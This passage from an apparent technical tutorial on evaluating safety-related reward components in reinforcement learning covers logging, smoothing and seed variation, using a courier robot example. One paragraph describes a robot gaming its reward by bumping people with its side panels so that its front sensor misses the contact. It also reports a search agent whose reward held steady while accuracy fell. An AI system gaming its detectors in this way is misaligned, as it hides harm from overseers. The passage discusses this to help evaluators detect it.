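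Ending an episode at the first violation limits the count to one. If the courier's round stops at the first bump, its pedestrian return is either 0 or −1, and the average measures only the share of rounds with a bump. Couriers B and C, which bump five and eight people on every full round, would both average −1. Their delivery returns would also be too low because their rounds would be cut short. In simulation, an evaluator can let the round continue after a bump. Where that is impossible, recording the number of steps before the first bump at least distinguishes a robot that hits someone at once from one that drives safely for an hour. The limit does no harm when the violation is final, as when an enemy kills the agent in the resource-gathering task of Felten and colleagues.

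A component can have the same limit even if the episode continues. In their breakable-bottles task, an agent carries bottles along a corridor and at every step has a 10 per cent chance of dropping one of those it holds. The component for dropped bottles is $f(s') - f(s)$, where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after the step, and $f$ is −1 if the agent has dropped any bottles and 0 otherwise. Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel:

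$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t)\big] = f(s_T) - f(s_0).$$

Since $f(s_0)$ is 0, the component return is −1 whether the agent drops one bottle or six. This may be what a designer wants if any breakage spoils the job, but it can't be used to count broken bottles. Conversely, a flag that stays on throughout a contact overcounts, because one bump that lasts eight steps counts as eight. This is why the courier's rules count each contact once.

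Evaluators often run several copies of an environment in parallel to save time, but this can bias the sample of episodes toward short ones. Suppose ten couriers start at once, each in its own copy. Half of all episodes last 100 steps with no bumps, and the other half last 900 steps with four bumps each, so the true average is two bumps per episode. If the evaluator stops when ten episodes have finished, on average about eight will be short, because a copy that draws a short episode can finish another before the long ones end. The recorded average is then less than one bump per episode. To avoid this, the evaluator can decide beforehand how many episodes each copy will contribute and wait for all of them to finish.

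Automatic restarts in parallel environments can also distort episode lengths. Under one Gymnasium setting, the first call to the step function after an episode ends only resets that environment, and the agent takes no action. Code that treats every call as a time step therefore counts one step too many in later episodes.

### Checking the record

Many of these faults reveal themselves if the evaluator compares the logged total with the components after each episode. The two should agree,

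$$\Big|\,G^{\text{logged}} - \sum_j w_j G_j\,\Big| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for rounding. In the five rounds above, the components gave an average total of 18.8. If the training program logged 23.8, the courier earned 5 points from something that the evaluator didn't record. A shaping reward of 0.05, paid at 100 steps per round, would account for it.

The total reward and the components it is checked against have to come from different places in the program. If the software calculates the logged total by adding up the logged components, the check will always succeed. If the training program normalises or clips rewards, the evaluator should take the total from before that stage. The check also has to use the weights in force at the time, so the log should include them.

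In some environments, the reward components can be checked against an existing single-objective version. In MO-Gymnasium's running task, the two components add up to the original single-objective reward when running forward is weighted 1.0 and the movement penalty 0.1. An evaluator can feed the same actions to both versions from the same starting state and compare the rewards. MO-Gymnasium's developers added automatic tests in October 2024 to check that its environments match Gymnasium's.

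The components can pass the check and still be inaccurate. If the courier's contact sensor misses half the bumps, those bumps are missing from both the components and the total, so the two still match. The evaluator therefore needs to count violations with a second detector that doesn't affect the reward.

Training adds another reason for this precaution besides unreliable sensors. The learning algorithm reinforces whatever behaviour raises the recorded reward, including behaviour the detector misses. If the contact sensor covers only the front bumper, a courier robot that learns to push past people with its side panels will improve its pedestrian return without hurting fewer people. An overhead camera could count those contacts during evaluation. If the sensor's count falls from 3 to 0.5 per round while the camera's stays at 3, the robot has probably learned to avoid the sensor. The designer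 should not add the camera's count to the reward, since the robot could then learn to exploit the camera's blind spots too.

Verma describes a search agent whose training reward, a weighted sum, held steady at 0.50 while the share of its answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Over the same period, the reward components for using sources, limiting cost and avoiding redundant searches improved. The drop was visible only in an accuracy measure recorded separately from the reward. The example comes from one practitioner's own runs, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

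A separate counter also helps when the environment's rules suppress a component. In the motorway-driving task of Felten and colleagues, a crash subtracts 1 point, but all the components are zero while the car is off the road, so a car that leaves the road and then crashes receives no penalty. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues count violations separately, but they use the same constraints as the reward, so an error in a constraint's definition would affect both.

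### Logs for language-model training

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, an episode is often one complete attempt at a task, including any searches the model makes along the way, and a program scores the resulting text. Verma recommends saving a record of each attempt. The main fields are:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Total reward | Shows the single number used in training |
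| Reward components | Show which term the model is exploiting |
| Versions of the reward code and the parser | Allow others to reproduce a score after the code changes |
| Full text of the attempt | Allows new code to score old attempts |
| Tool calls and a digest of the results | Show whether the model searched and whether its answer rests on what it found |
| Error flags | Separate unreadable or truncated text from poor answers |

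The version numbers matter because the components often depend on a parser, a program that extracts the searches and the final answer from the text. Verma notes that in veRL, a software framework for this kind of training, the reward function often receives only the model's text and the correct answer, so everything else has to be parsed from the text. If a new parser misses some searches, the search component will drop even though the model behaves as before. If the full text is saved, the evaluator can run both parsers on the same attempts and see whether the parser or the model caused the drop.

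The reward code's version also tells the evaluator how to perform the check on the total. Verma's later search agent used a formula that is not a weighted sum:

$$R = F_1 + F_1 \cdot \sigma(F_1) \cdot A.$$

Here $F_1$ measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1, $A$ is the sum of the other components, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If $F_1$ is 0.5 and $A$ is 1, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.62 × 1, or about 0.81. An evaluator who added the two would get 1.5 and wrongly suspect a fault. If $F_1$ is 0, the total is 0 whatever the other components are, so an evaluator who sees only the total can't distinguish a wrong answer reached after a careful search from a guess.

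Full records take up a lot of space. Verma's compromise is to save everything during evaluation and, if necessary, only a sample during training. Sampling can miss rare violations. If one attempt in 1,000 contains a violation, 10,000 attempts will contain about ten, but a 5 per cent sample has roughly a 60 per cent chance of including none of them. The components are only a few numbers per attempt, so an evaluator can usually keep them for every attempt and sample only the text. The evaluator can also save the text of every attempt in which a detector finds a violation, but still needs the random sample to find violations the detector missed.

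Verma also recommends testing the reward code on hand-made examples of good, bad and nearly correct answers before training, because a mistake in the code can look just like a failure to learn. The courier's designers could do the same by staging a clean round, a round with one bump and a round in which the robot passes within a centimetre of someone. They could write down the component returns they expect from each round and compare them with the log.

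## Smoothing and what it removes

A curve of component returns is usually jagged, partly by chance, because evaluators run only a few episodes at each checkpoint, and partly because the policy itself changes between checkpoints. *Smoothing* replaces each point with an average over nearby or earlier points. This makes a trend easier to see, but it can also make a serious violation look minor.

### Two formulas

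Let $x_t$ be the component return at checkpoint $t$. The *moving average* over $k$ points is

$$m_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} x_{t-i},$$

which gives the last $k$ points equal weight and ignores everything older. The *exponential average* is

$$s_t = b\,s_{t-1} + (1-b)\,x_t,$$

where $b$ lies between 0 and 1. The newest point has a weight of $1-b$, the one before it $b(1-b)$, the one before that $b^2(1-b)$, and so on. Old points fade but never drop out completely.

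Papers differ on which term the smoothing parameter multiplies. *Automatic Curriculum Learning with Gradient Reward Signals* (2023) applies it to the previous average, like $b$ here, while *Quantum Optical Reinforcement Learning via Spectrum-Resolved Hong-Ou-Mandel Interference* (2026) applies it to the newest point. A value of 0.9 means heavy smoothing under the first convention and hardly any under the second, so a caption that gives only "smoothing 0.9" is ambiguous.

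If the points vary independently around a constant level, a moving average over $k$ points divides their standard deviation by $\sqrt{k}$, and an exponential average that gives weight $b$ to its previous value multiplies it by $\sqrt{(1-b)/(1+b)}$. At $b = 0.9$ that factor is about 0.23, the same as for a moving average over 19 points.

Smoothing averages the results of different policies from the same run, and the smoothed value may describe none of them. If the courier robot bumps nobody at one checkpoint and four people per round at the next, the average is two people per round, although neither policy has that rate. Smoothing is easy to confuse with two other averages that go into the same curve: the average over evaluation episodes, which describes one policy, and the average over seeds, which combines separate runs.

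Averaging over seeds also smooths the curve. Patterson and colleagues warn that mean performance can look reasonably smooth while the individual agents behave erratically. When returns come from training episodes, averaging over episodes also means averaging over time, because the policy keeps changing as the episodes accumulate. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that averaging over a larger number of recent training episodes provides more data but mixes several policies.

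### One bad checkpoint

Suppose the courier bumps ten people per round at one checkpoint and nobody at any other. A second courier starts bumping ten people per round at the same checkpoint and never stops. The table shows the pedestrian curve for each, smoothed with $b = 0.9$ or with a ten-point moving average, with checkpoints counted from the first bad one.

| Checkpoint | One bad checkpoint: exponential | One bad checkpoint: moving | Lasting change: exponential | Lasting change: moving |
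|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −1.0 | −1 | −1.0 | −1 |
| 5th | −0.66 | −1 | −4.1 | −5 |
| 10th | −0.39 | −1 | −6.5 | −10 |
| 11th | −0.35 | 0 | −6.9 | −10 |
| 22nd | −0.11 | 0 | −9.0 | −10 |

The exponential average turns the single checkpoint at −10 into a dip to −1 that then fades. The moving average spreads it over ten checkpoints at −1, so a reader would reasonably conclude that the robot bumped one person per round for a while. If the firm tolerates at most four bumps per round, the robot broke that limit with ten, but both smoothed curves stay within it.

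The same smoothing does much less damage to the delivery component. Suppose deliveries fall from 20 parcels to 10 at one checkpoint and then recover. The smoothed curve dips to 19, but the evaluator loses little, because the firm wants to know the usual level of deliveries and every checkpoint contributes to it. A well-trained courier's pedestrian component is zero at most checkpoints, so nearly all of its information is in the exceptions. Its errors are also one-sided, since a good delivery round can make up for a bad one, but no later round can offset ten bumps by having fewer than zero.

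A bad checkpoint in the middle of training is harmless in itself if the training took place in simulation and nobody ever deploys that copy of the robot, but it is still evidence about the training process. If the policy can go from zero bumps to ten and back between neighbouring checkpoints, the quality of the final copy depends partly on when training happened to stop.

### Lag, edges and future points

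At $b = 0.9$, the smoothed curve takes 22 checkpoints to show 90 per cent of a lasting change, because 22 is the smallest $n$ for which $1 - 0.9^n$ exceeds 0.9. With a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, that is 220,000 steps of training. If training ends five checkpoints after the courier starts hitting people, the smoothed curve ends at −4.1, although the robot the firm is about to deploy hits ten people per round. On a steady slope, the exponential average lags by $b/(1-b) = 9$ checkpoints and a ten-point moving average by 4.5.

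The start of the curve depends on the value chosen for $s_0$. Suppose an untrained robot bumps into eight people every round. If the software sets $s_0$ to zero, the robot's smoothed pedestrian curve begins at −0.8, continues to −1.5 and sinks towards −8. The robot appears to start out almost harmless and get worse, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Dividing $s_t$ by $1-b^t$ corrects this. Starting from the first observed value also avoids the problem, but that value still has 35 per cent of the weight ten checkpoints later.

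A *centred* window averages points on both sides of a checkpoint, which removes the lag on a steady slope but also makes changes appear before they happen. With an 11-point window, a jump at checkpoint 50 starts to show at checkpoint 45. If the designer raised the pedestrian weight at checkpoint 50, the robot would seem to have started improving before the change, for some other reason.

Near the end of training, a centred window extends past the last data point, and some software fills the gap with zeros. With an 11-point window, the last smoothed value is then an average of six real values and five zeros. A steady 20 parcels appears to fall to 10.9, and a steady two bumps to 1.1. The drop in bumps looks like progress, while the drop in parcels looks like a collapse and will probably prompt somebody to check the code.

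### Bands drawn after smoothing

Many plots surround the line with a shaded band for the variation between runs. If the evaluator smooths each run first and then calculates the band, the band leaves out most of the variation between checkpoints. Suppose the runs differ in their long-term pedestrian return with a standard deviation of 1, and each run also fluctuates independently from checkpoint to checkpoint with a standard deviation of 3. At any one checkpoint, the standard deviation across runs is

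$$\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.2.$$

Smoothing with $b = 0.9$ divides the variance of the fluctuations by 19 and leaves the long-term differences alone, so the standard deviation becomes

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2/19} \approx 1.2.$$

The narrower band correctly describes the smoothed curves, but a firm that picks one run and deploys its last checkpoint faces the wider spread of the raw values. The evaluator should calculate the band from the raw values or state that it comes from smoothed ones.

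### Components that stop adding up

The moving average and the exponential average are both *linear*. For such a smoother $S$ and constant weights,

$$S\Big(\sum_j w_j x_j\Big) = \sum_j w_j\, S(x_j).$$

The smoothed components still add up to the smoothed total if the evaluator uses the same method, setting and edge treatment for every curve. A reader can then check the plot the same way as the log.

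This relation fails when the components are smoothed with different settings. Suppose a robot switches from behaving like courier A (20 parcels, no bumps) to behaving like courier B (30 parcels, five bumps) at one checkpoint. With a weight of 2 on bumps, the total stays at 20. If both components are smoothed with $b = 0.9$, the next point shows 21 parcels and 0.5 bumps, which gives a total of 21 − 1 = 20. If the evaluator instead uses $b = 0.5$ for the bumps, the next point shows 21 parcels and 2.5 bumps, which gives 21 − 5 = 16, so the plot implies a fall in the total that never happened.

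An evaluator can easily end up smoothing different curves with different settings. *Automatic Curriculum Learning with Gradient Reward Signals* used a larger smoothing parameter for values that the program logged more often, which makes sense when each graph is read on its own. For component curves, it is better to log every component at the same checkpoints and smooth them all with the same parameter.

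A *running median* replaces each point with the middle value of its window. It isn't linear, so the smoothed components may not add up to the smoothed total. Suppose three checkpoints have 20, 24 and 28 parcels and 0, 5 and 1 bumps. At one point per parcel and minus two per bump, their totals are 20, 14 and 26. The mean total is 20, which matches the total computed from the means of 24 parcels and 2 bumps. The median total is also 20, but the medians of 24 parcels and 1 bump give a total of 22.

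The median has a worse defect for ethical components. It deletes any event that occupies less than half of the window, so a three-point median turns the lone checkpoint at −10 into 0. Engineers value this property when outliers are faulty measurements, but in a count of people hit, an isolated outlier may be the most important value. *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning* (2024) applies a rolling median to its learning curves and then Bezier interpolation, which draws a smooth curve from the resulting points.

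### What researchers disclose

Readers can allow for these effects only if researchers explain what they did. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec et al., 2024) compared the learning curves in a selection of influential papers and found that no aspect of their presentation was uniform. The papers almost never justified their presentation choices and sometimes didn't state what those choices were.

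Some papers plotted training returns on the vertical axis, others plotted returns from separate evaluation with exploration off, and a few older ones did not specify the measure. The horizontal axis showed policy updates or epochs in older papers and interactions with the environment in most later ones. The shaded area showed a standard deviation in some papers and half a standard deviation, the full range or a 95 per cent confidence interval in others. Several papers did not define the shading or had none.

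Huang and colleagues list seven papers with raw curves. They suspect two papers of smoothing without saying so, and report that two more mention smoothing but don't describe the method. Only *First Return, Then Explore*, by Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, described its smoothing precisely. Two papers appear both in the list of raw curves and among those that smoothed or probably did, which may be a mistake in the review or may reflect how hard it is to detect smoothing from a plot. The sample is small and hand-picked, and its examples of smoothing date from 2021 or earlier, so it can't establish how common unreported or poorly described smoothing is today.

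When researchers publish only smoothed curves, others may have to repeat the experiments to make a comparison. Huang and colleagues wanted to compare Cleanba, their platform for distributed training, with an older system called IMPALA. They report that they had to run the experiments again because the two teams that had already replicated IMPALA's results had shared only smoothed curves for some of the games.

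In principle, a reader can undo an exponential average. Rearranging the formula for $b = 0.9$ gives

$$x_t = 10\,s_t - 9\,s_{t-1},$$

which recovers −10 from a smoothed curve that goes from 0 to −1. But this requires knowing $b$ and having accurate numbers. Someone who reads each value off a printed graph with an error of 0.1 can be wrong by as much as 1.9 about the original.

### Scores taken from a smoothed curve

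Smoothing matters more when researchers use the smoothed value as the result. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) does this openly and includes enough detail to show what difference it makes. Its method, TCIRL, infers a hidden rule that determines when an environment's behaviour changes permanently. In one of the paper's two tasks, a simulated patient begins a lasting recovery only after the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order. In the other, the agent has to avoid congestion caused by a certain pattern of traffic signals.

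Corazza and colleagues trained each method on 50 seeds and evaluated it every 1,000 steps, at 501 checkpoints, running 50 episodes at each checkpoint. They smoothed each seed's curve with an exponential average whose time constant was 10,000 steps, equivalent to a $b$ of about 0.9. A seed's final score is the last point of its smoothed curve, so the final policy's results have only about a tenth of the weight in that score, and the last 20 checkpoints together have about 88 per cent.

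Smoothing makes little difference for TCIRL. When the standard deviation of each seed's return was taken over the last 20 checkpoints, the median across seeds was at most 0.6 points, on tasks where no return can exceed 100. For two versions of a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard neural-network method, the medians ranged from 5.1 to 21.0 points. When Corazza and colleagues scored only the final checkpoint, TCIRL still outscored the stronger DQN version in both tasks, so smoothing didn't create their main result. The DQN scores spread more widely across seeds than they had with smoothing, so smoothing had made those agents look more consistent than their final policies were.

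Their figures for the patient task show that in 39 of the 50 seeds of the stronger DQN version, the patient reached the recovery phase in at least 90 per cent of episodes at one of the last 20 checkpoints, but in 20 per cent or less at a later one. With 50 episodes per checkpoint, chance could hardly produce such a fall if the policy had not changed. Yet by the smoothed measure, 34 seeds (68 per cent) ended with policies that reached recovery in most episodes. The two groups total 73, so at least 23 of the 50 seeds are in both and count as successes on the smoothed curve although their policies had recently collapsed.

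### When smoothing helps

Smoothing is most useful when most of the jaggedness is due to chance. Suppose a courier bumps 0.5 people per round on average, the bumps are independent, and the evaluator runs five rounds at each checkpoint. The estimate at each checkpoint has a standard error of about 0.32, so a gradual improvement from 0.6 to 0.4 would be almost invisible in the raw points. Smoothing with $b = 0.9$ reduces the error to about 0.07. The evaluator would need 95 rounds per checkpoint to match that precision without smoothing.

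Unlike smoothing, the extra rounds would separate chance from real changes in the policy. Echevarrieta and colleagues did this on seven simulated control tasks with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. They evaluated every policy from 500 starting states and measured how far its return had fallen from the best so far. On their scale, 0 means the current policy is the best yet, and 1 means it has fallen to the average of all policies so far or below. The median ranged from 0.02 on a lunar-landing task to 0.44 on a two-legged walking task. Because each value is based on 500 episodes, the larger falls mostly reflect real changes in the policy. They measured a single return for each task, so the size of such swings in an ethical component is still unknown.

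An evaluator who smooths should state the method, its setting, and the window in both points and training steps. With a $b$ of 0.9, the window covers ten times as much training when checkpoints are 10,000 steps apart as when they are 1,000 apart. The raw points should appear behind the smoothed line in a paler colour. *Quantum Optical Reinforcement Learning via Spectrum-Resolved Hong-Ou-Mandel Interference* plots both in the same panel and uses the exponential average only for display. It reports a separate metric, apparently the highest 100-episode moving average. For an ethical component, the highest average would come from the robot's safest stretch of episodes, so the evaluator would want the lowest instead.

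When there are too many raw points to plot, the evaluator can group them into bins. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) divides training into 100 equal intervals and plots the mean return in each, mainly because episodes end at different steps in different runs. Its PPO runs last 10 million steps and its episodes at most 1,000, so each bin contains roughly 100 episodes or more. A single episode at −10 among 100 clean ones would lower the bin's mean by only about 0.1. The paper's definition of binning also allows functions other than the mean, so an evaluator could plot the lowest return in each bin as a second line.

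The plot should also mark the ethical component's worst checkpoint with its raw value. This value should be read with caution, because the worst of many noisy estimates is partly bad luck. If the courier that averages 0.5 bumps per round never changed, the worst of 500 five-round checkpoints would usually show at least eight bumps, or 1.6 per round. To test for this, the evaluator can load the saved copy from that checkpoint and run it for a few hundred new rounds. If the average returns to 0.5, the bad value was chance, and if it stays near 1.6, training did produce a more dangerous robot.

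## Variation between training runs

If the courier firm loads a saved checkpoint and drives a few hundred more rounds, it learns about only one robot. If it trains again, changing only the seed, it gets another robot, which may treat pedestrians quite differently. To judge the training method, an evaluator has to train several times and describe how the results vary.

### Why runs diverge

Patterson and colleagues sort the causes of variation between runs into nature, the random weights an agent starts with, and nurture, the experience it collects. That experience depends on chance events in the environment and on the agent's own exploration. Small differences in experience can grow, because the agent's policy determines what data it learns from next. Suppose one courier bumps somebody on its first trip across the market square and starts to avoid the square. It gets little practice among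 crowds and may never learn to drive through them well. Another courier crosses safely a few times by luck, keeps going back and learns to weave between people.

Fixing the random seed doesn't always make a training run reproducible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) points out that graphics processors and machine-learning software can add randomness that the seed doesn't control. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) says that exact repetition on such hardware is often impractical and advises researchers to plan for the variation.

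Measures of harm also vary between runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned language models on the same data with the same settings and five different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Fine-tuning made every model substantially more harmful, so the direction of the change was reliable, but its size varied with the seed.

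### Runs and episodes

Suppose the firm trains five couriers and tests each for 100 rounds. It has 500 rounds of data but only five independent results of the training method. Let the couriers' long-term bump rates have a standard deviation of $\sigma_b = 2$ between runs, and let the rounds of any one courier have a standard deviation of $\sigma_w = 2$. With $n$ runs of $m$ rounds each, the overall average has a standard error of

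$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}} = \sqrt{\frac{4}{5} + \frac{4}{500}} \approx 0.90.$$

An evaluator who treated all 500 rounds as independent would get $\sqrt{8/500} \approx 0.13$, about a seventh of the true figure. Testing each courier for 10,000 rounds would only reduce the true figure to 0.89, because the first term depends only on the number of runs. Rounds are the right unit only if the firm has already chosen a robot and wants to know how it behaves.

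*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained on random rewards, treats each training seed as one observation, because its 200 test questions are not 200 independent seeds. To compare two conditions, it subtracts their scores seed by seed and tries every combination of signs for these differences. The two-sided p-value is the share of combinations whose sum is at least as far from zero as the observed sum. With five seeds there are $2^5 = 32$ combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 6.25 per cent, which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

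*PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, also uses five seeds and a sign-reversal test, but applies the test to results paired by seed and episode. With 10 to 50 episodes per seed, there are 50 to 250 pairs, so the p-value can be very small. Such a result is good evidence that the trained agents differ, but much weaker evidence that the training methods do, because all the episodes for one seed come from the same pair of policies.

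### Measures of spread

Suppose ten couriers, trained with different seeds, average 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 7 bumps per round. Their mean is 2.5. Evaluators can describe the variation in several ways, which answer different questions:

| Measure | Ten couriers | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.96 | How far from the mean does a run typically fall? |
| Standard error | 0.62 | How far from the method's true mean does an average of ten runs typically fall? |
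| 95% confidence interval | 1.1 to 3.9 | Which values of the true mean are compatible with these runs? |
| Tolerance interval for 60% of runs, at 95% confidence | 0 to 7 | What range contains at least 60% of all the couriers this method would produce? |

For $n$ runs with values $x_i$ and mean $\bar{x}$, the standard deviation and the standard error are

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

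The confidence interval is $\bar{x} \pm t \cdot \text{SE}$, where the multiplier $t$ allows for $s$ being an estimate. At 95 per cent confidence, $t$ is 2.262 for ten runs and 4.303 for three. Confidence of 95 per cent means that if the firm trained many new sets of ten couriers and calculated an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true mean.

This formula assumes that results follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The *percentile bootstrap* avoids that assumption. The evaluator draws ten values at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. After doing this perhaps 10,000 times, the evaluator discards the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent of the means, and the remaining range is the interval. For the ten couriers, it runs from roughly 1.4 to 3.8. The method can only reuse observed results, so if five couriers all finish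 without a bump, every resample averages zero and the interval runs from zero to zero.

More runs narrow the confidence interval for the average bump rate, but they don't reduce the variation between couriers. Even if the firm tested 1,000 couriers and knew the average very precisely, the next courier could still hit seven people per round. The firm needs a tolerance interval to assess that risk. If the evaluator makes no assumption about the distribution, at least 46 runs are needed for the range from the lowest to the highest result to cover 90 per cent of couriers with 95 per cent confidence. An upper limit alone, which is enough for bumps, takes 29 runs.

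### Averages that match no run

Suppose half the runs end with a robot like courier B, which delivers 30 parcels and bumps five people, and half with one like courier A, which delivers 20 and bumps nobody. The component means are 25 parcels and 2.5 bumps, which match neither robot. At a weight of 2, every run totals 20, so a plot of total reward would show no variation between seeds and the training would look reproducible. Separate component curves with wide bands would reveal the variation, but they wouldn't show that the robots that deliver more are the ones that bump people. The evaluator needs a scatter plot to see that, with one point per run, parcels on one axis and bumps on the other.

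Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on a task in which a car has to climb a hill, and the agents' returns split into two groups. The mean return was about −425, but most agents finished near −450 and a smaller group near −250. Patterson and colleagues suggest plotting the median agent's curve as representative. With several reward components, however, the median agent for deliveries may be far from the median for bumps.

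Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* by counting how many runs end in each policy. In their Space Traders task, a ship travels from planet A to planet B and back. On each leg the agent can fly indirectly, which is slow but always safe; fly directly, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time; or teleport, which takes no time and succeeds 85 per cent of the time. One reward component is 1 for a safe return, and the other is minus the time taken. The agent should be as fast as possible while returning safely on at least 88 per cent of trips.

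Ding and colleagues name the nine deterministic policies by the initials of their two choices. The best is DI, direct out and indirect back. They trained several algorithms 20 times each. The table shows how many runs ended in each policy for a standard multi-objective version of Q-learning, the same algorithm with an added penalty for losing the ship, and MOSS, a new algorithm that also keeps statistics about whole episodes.

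| Final policy | Safe returns | Average time | Standard | With penalty | MOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI (best) | 90% | 14.5 | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| ID | 90% | 19.9 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| II | 100% | 22.0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| IT | 85% | 12.0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| TI | 85% | 8.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| DD | 81% | 12.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A quarter of the 20 MOSS runs break the safety limit, which is why the average time over all the runs is so low, at 13.5. The average rate of safe returns is 88.75 per cent, which meets the limit. No deterministic policy can meet the limit with a time that low.

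The standard algorithm usually ends in ID because it evaluates the return leg in isolation. A direct flight home succeeds 90 per cent of the time, which is above the limit, and is faster than an indirect one, so the algorithm chooses it regardless of how the ship came. The outward leg then has to be the safe one. The remaining variation came from noise in the algorithm's estimates. When Ding and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, so that late chance events had little effect, all 20 standard runs ended in ID, the wrong policy. MOSS with the same change found DI in all 20 runs, but it also chose DI in all 20 runs of a modified task in which ID was the best policy. Agreement between seeds is therefore evidence that a method is stable, but not that it has learned the right policy.

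### The interquartile mean

A single bad run can move a mean a long way, and some researchers therefore leave out the extremes. The *interquartile mean*, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend for benchmarks, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose six of eight couriers average 0.1 bumps per round, the seventh averages 6 and the eighth 8. The mean is

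$$\frac{6 \times 0.1 + 6 + 8}{8} = 1.825.$$

For the eight courier robots, the interquartile mean drops the two worst and two of the good ones. The remaining four values are all 0.1, so the mean is 0.1, the same as if all eight robots were as careful as those four.

Agarwal and colleagues use the interquartile mean for a different purpose, to combine scores from many video games, scaled so that random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. Two of the algorithms they examined score above 50 on one game, *James Bond*, which then dominates their mean over 55 games. The median can miss poor results, since an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without lowering it. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to a single game than the mean and responds to more of the scores than the median. It also needs fewer runs than the median. When Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms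 100 times on each of 26 games, the medians were still quite uncertain at 50 runs, while the interquartile means had much narrower intervals.

An extreme score in a collection of games often reflects a peculiarity of the game, but within one task it means that training produced an unusual agent. Patterson and colleagues found rare catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested, including lunar landers that flew away and agents that learned to jump off a cliff immediately. They argue that dropping these agents ignores the algorithm's shortcomings. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use the mean for a similar reason: anyone who wants a reliable algorithm needs a measure that includes the worst results.

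*Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports interquartile means of data throughput for individual network settings because they are less sensitive to outlying seeds. That may be reasonable for measuring how much data a typical run transmits, but when the firm evaluates bumps, it most needs to know about the outlying seeds.

Another statistic from Agarwal and colleagues, the *optimality gap*, adapts better to an ethical component. It averages the amount by which runs fall short of a target and gives no credit for exceeding it, so good runs can lower the average but can't cancel out bad ones. If the firm tolerates 0.5 bumps per round, six of the eight couriers are within the limit and the other two exceed it by 5.5 and 7.5, so the average excess is 13/8, or about 1.6.

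### How many seeds

A comparison of two methods can find a difference that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give an example of each. They compared two sets of five runs on a simulated running task and found a significant difference (p = 0.031), even though both sets came from the same algorithm. They then compared two variants of that algorithm, which averaged 3,523 and 4,905 points in a pilot with five seeds each. If the true difference was as large as the observed one, a test with five seeds per variant would miss it 51 per cent of the time, and a test with ten would miss it 19 per cent of the time.

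*Power analysis* turns this into a rule for choosing the number of seeds. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$, the number of seeds for each method is roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds. At a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 seeds for each method, a difference of 3 points about 44 and a difference of 2 points 100.

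The formula can recommend too few seeds because the estimate of $s$ usually comes from a small pilot and tends to be too low. Colas and colleagues calculate that a plausible underestimate from five pilot runs could reduce the recommended number from 17 seeds to 7. They advise at least 20 pilot runs and more seeds in the main experiment than the formula requires.

Confidence intervals can also be unreliable when they are based on too few runs. Jordan and colleagues ran eight algorithms on 14 classic tasks, about 334,000 times for each combination, enough to know the true averages almost exactly. They then drew small samples of these runs and checked how often bootstrap intervals missed the true values. With all tasks weighted equally, the intervals reached their stated reliability only at about 100 runs per combination. This was a demanding test, because the intervals had to be right for all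 eight algorithms at once.

Other settings need fewer runs. Agarwal and colleagues found good bootstrap intervals with ten runs per game, but they pooled results from 26 games. Patterson and colleagues examined a task on which about 5 per cent of DQN agents fail badly. A set of ten runs has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no such failure, in which case the average is too high and the agent looks more consistent than it is. On that task, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 for an accurate mean. Colas and colleagues also advise against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 seeds.

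A few training runs can give similar results by chance, which makes the variation between runs look smaller than it is. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained agents with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. With only three seeds, the confidence bands overlapped for most of training and the ranking of the methods was unclear. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results that the next 17 did not match.

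Agreement is most tempting when it concerns violations. Suppose five couriers finish training and none of them ever bumps anybody in testing. If a share $p$ of all couriers trained this way were violators, five runs would contain none with probability $(1-p)^5$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45,$$

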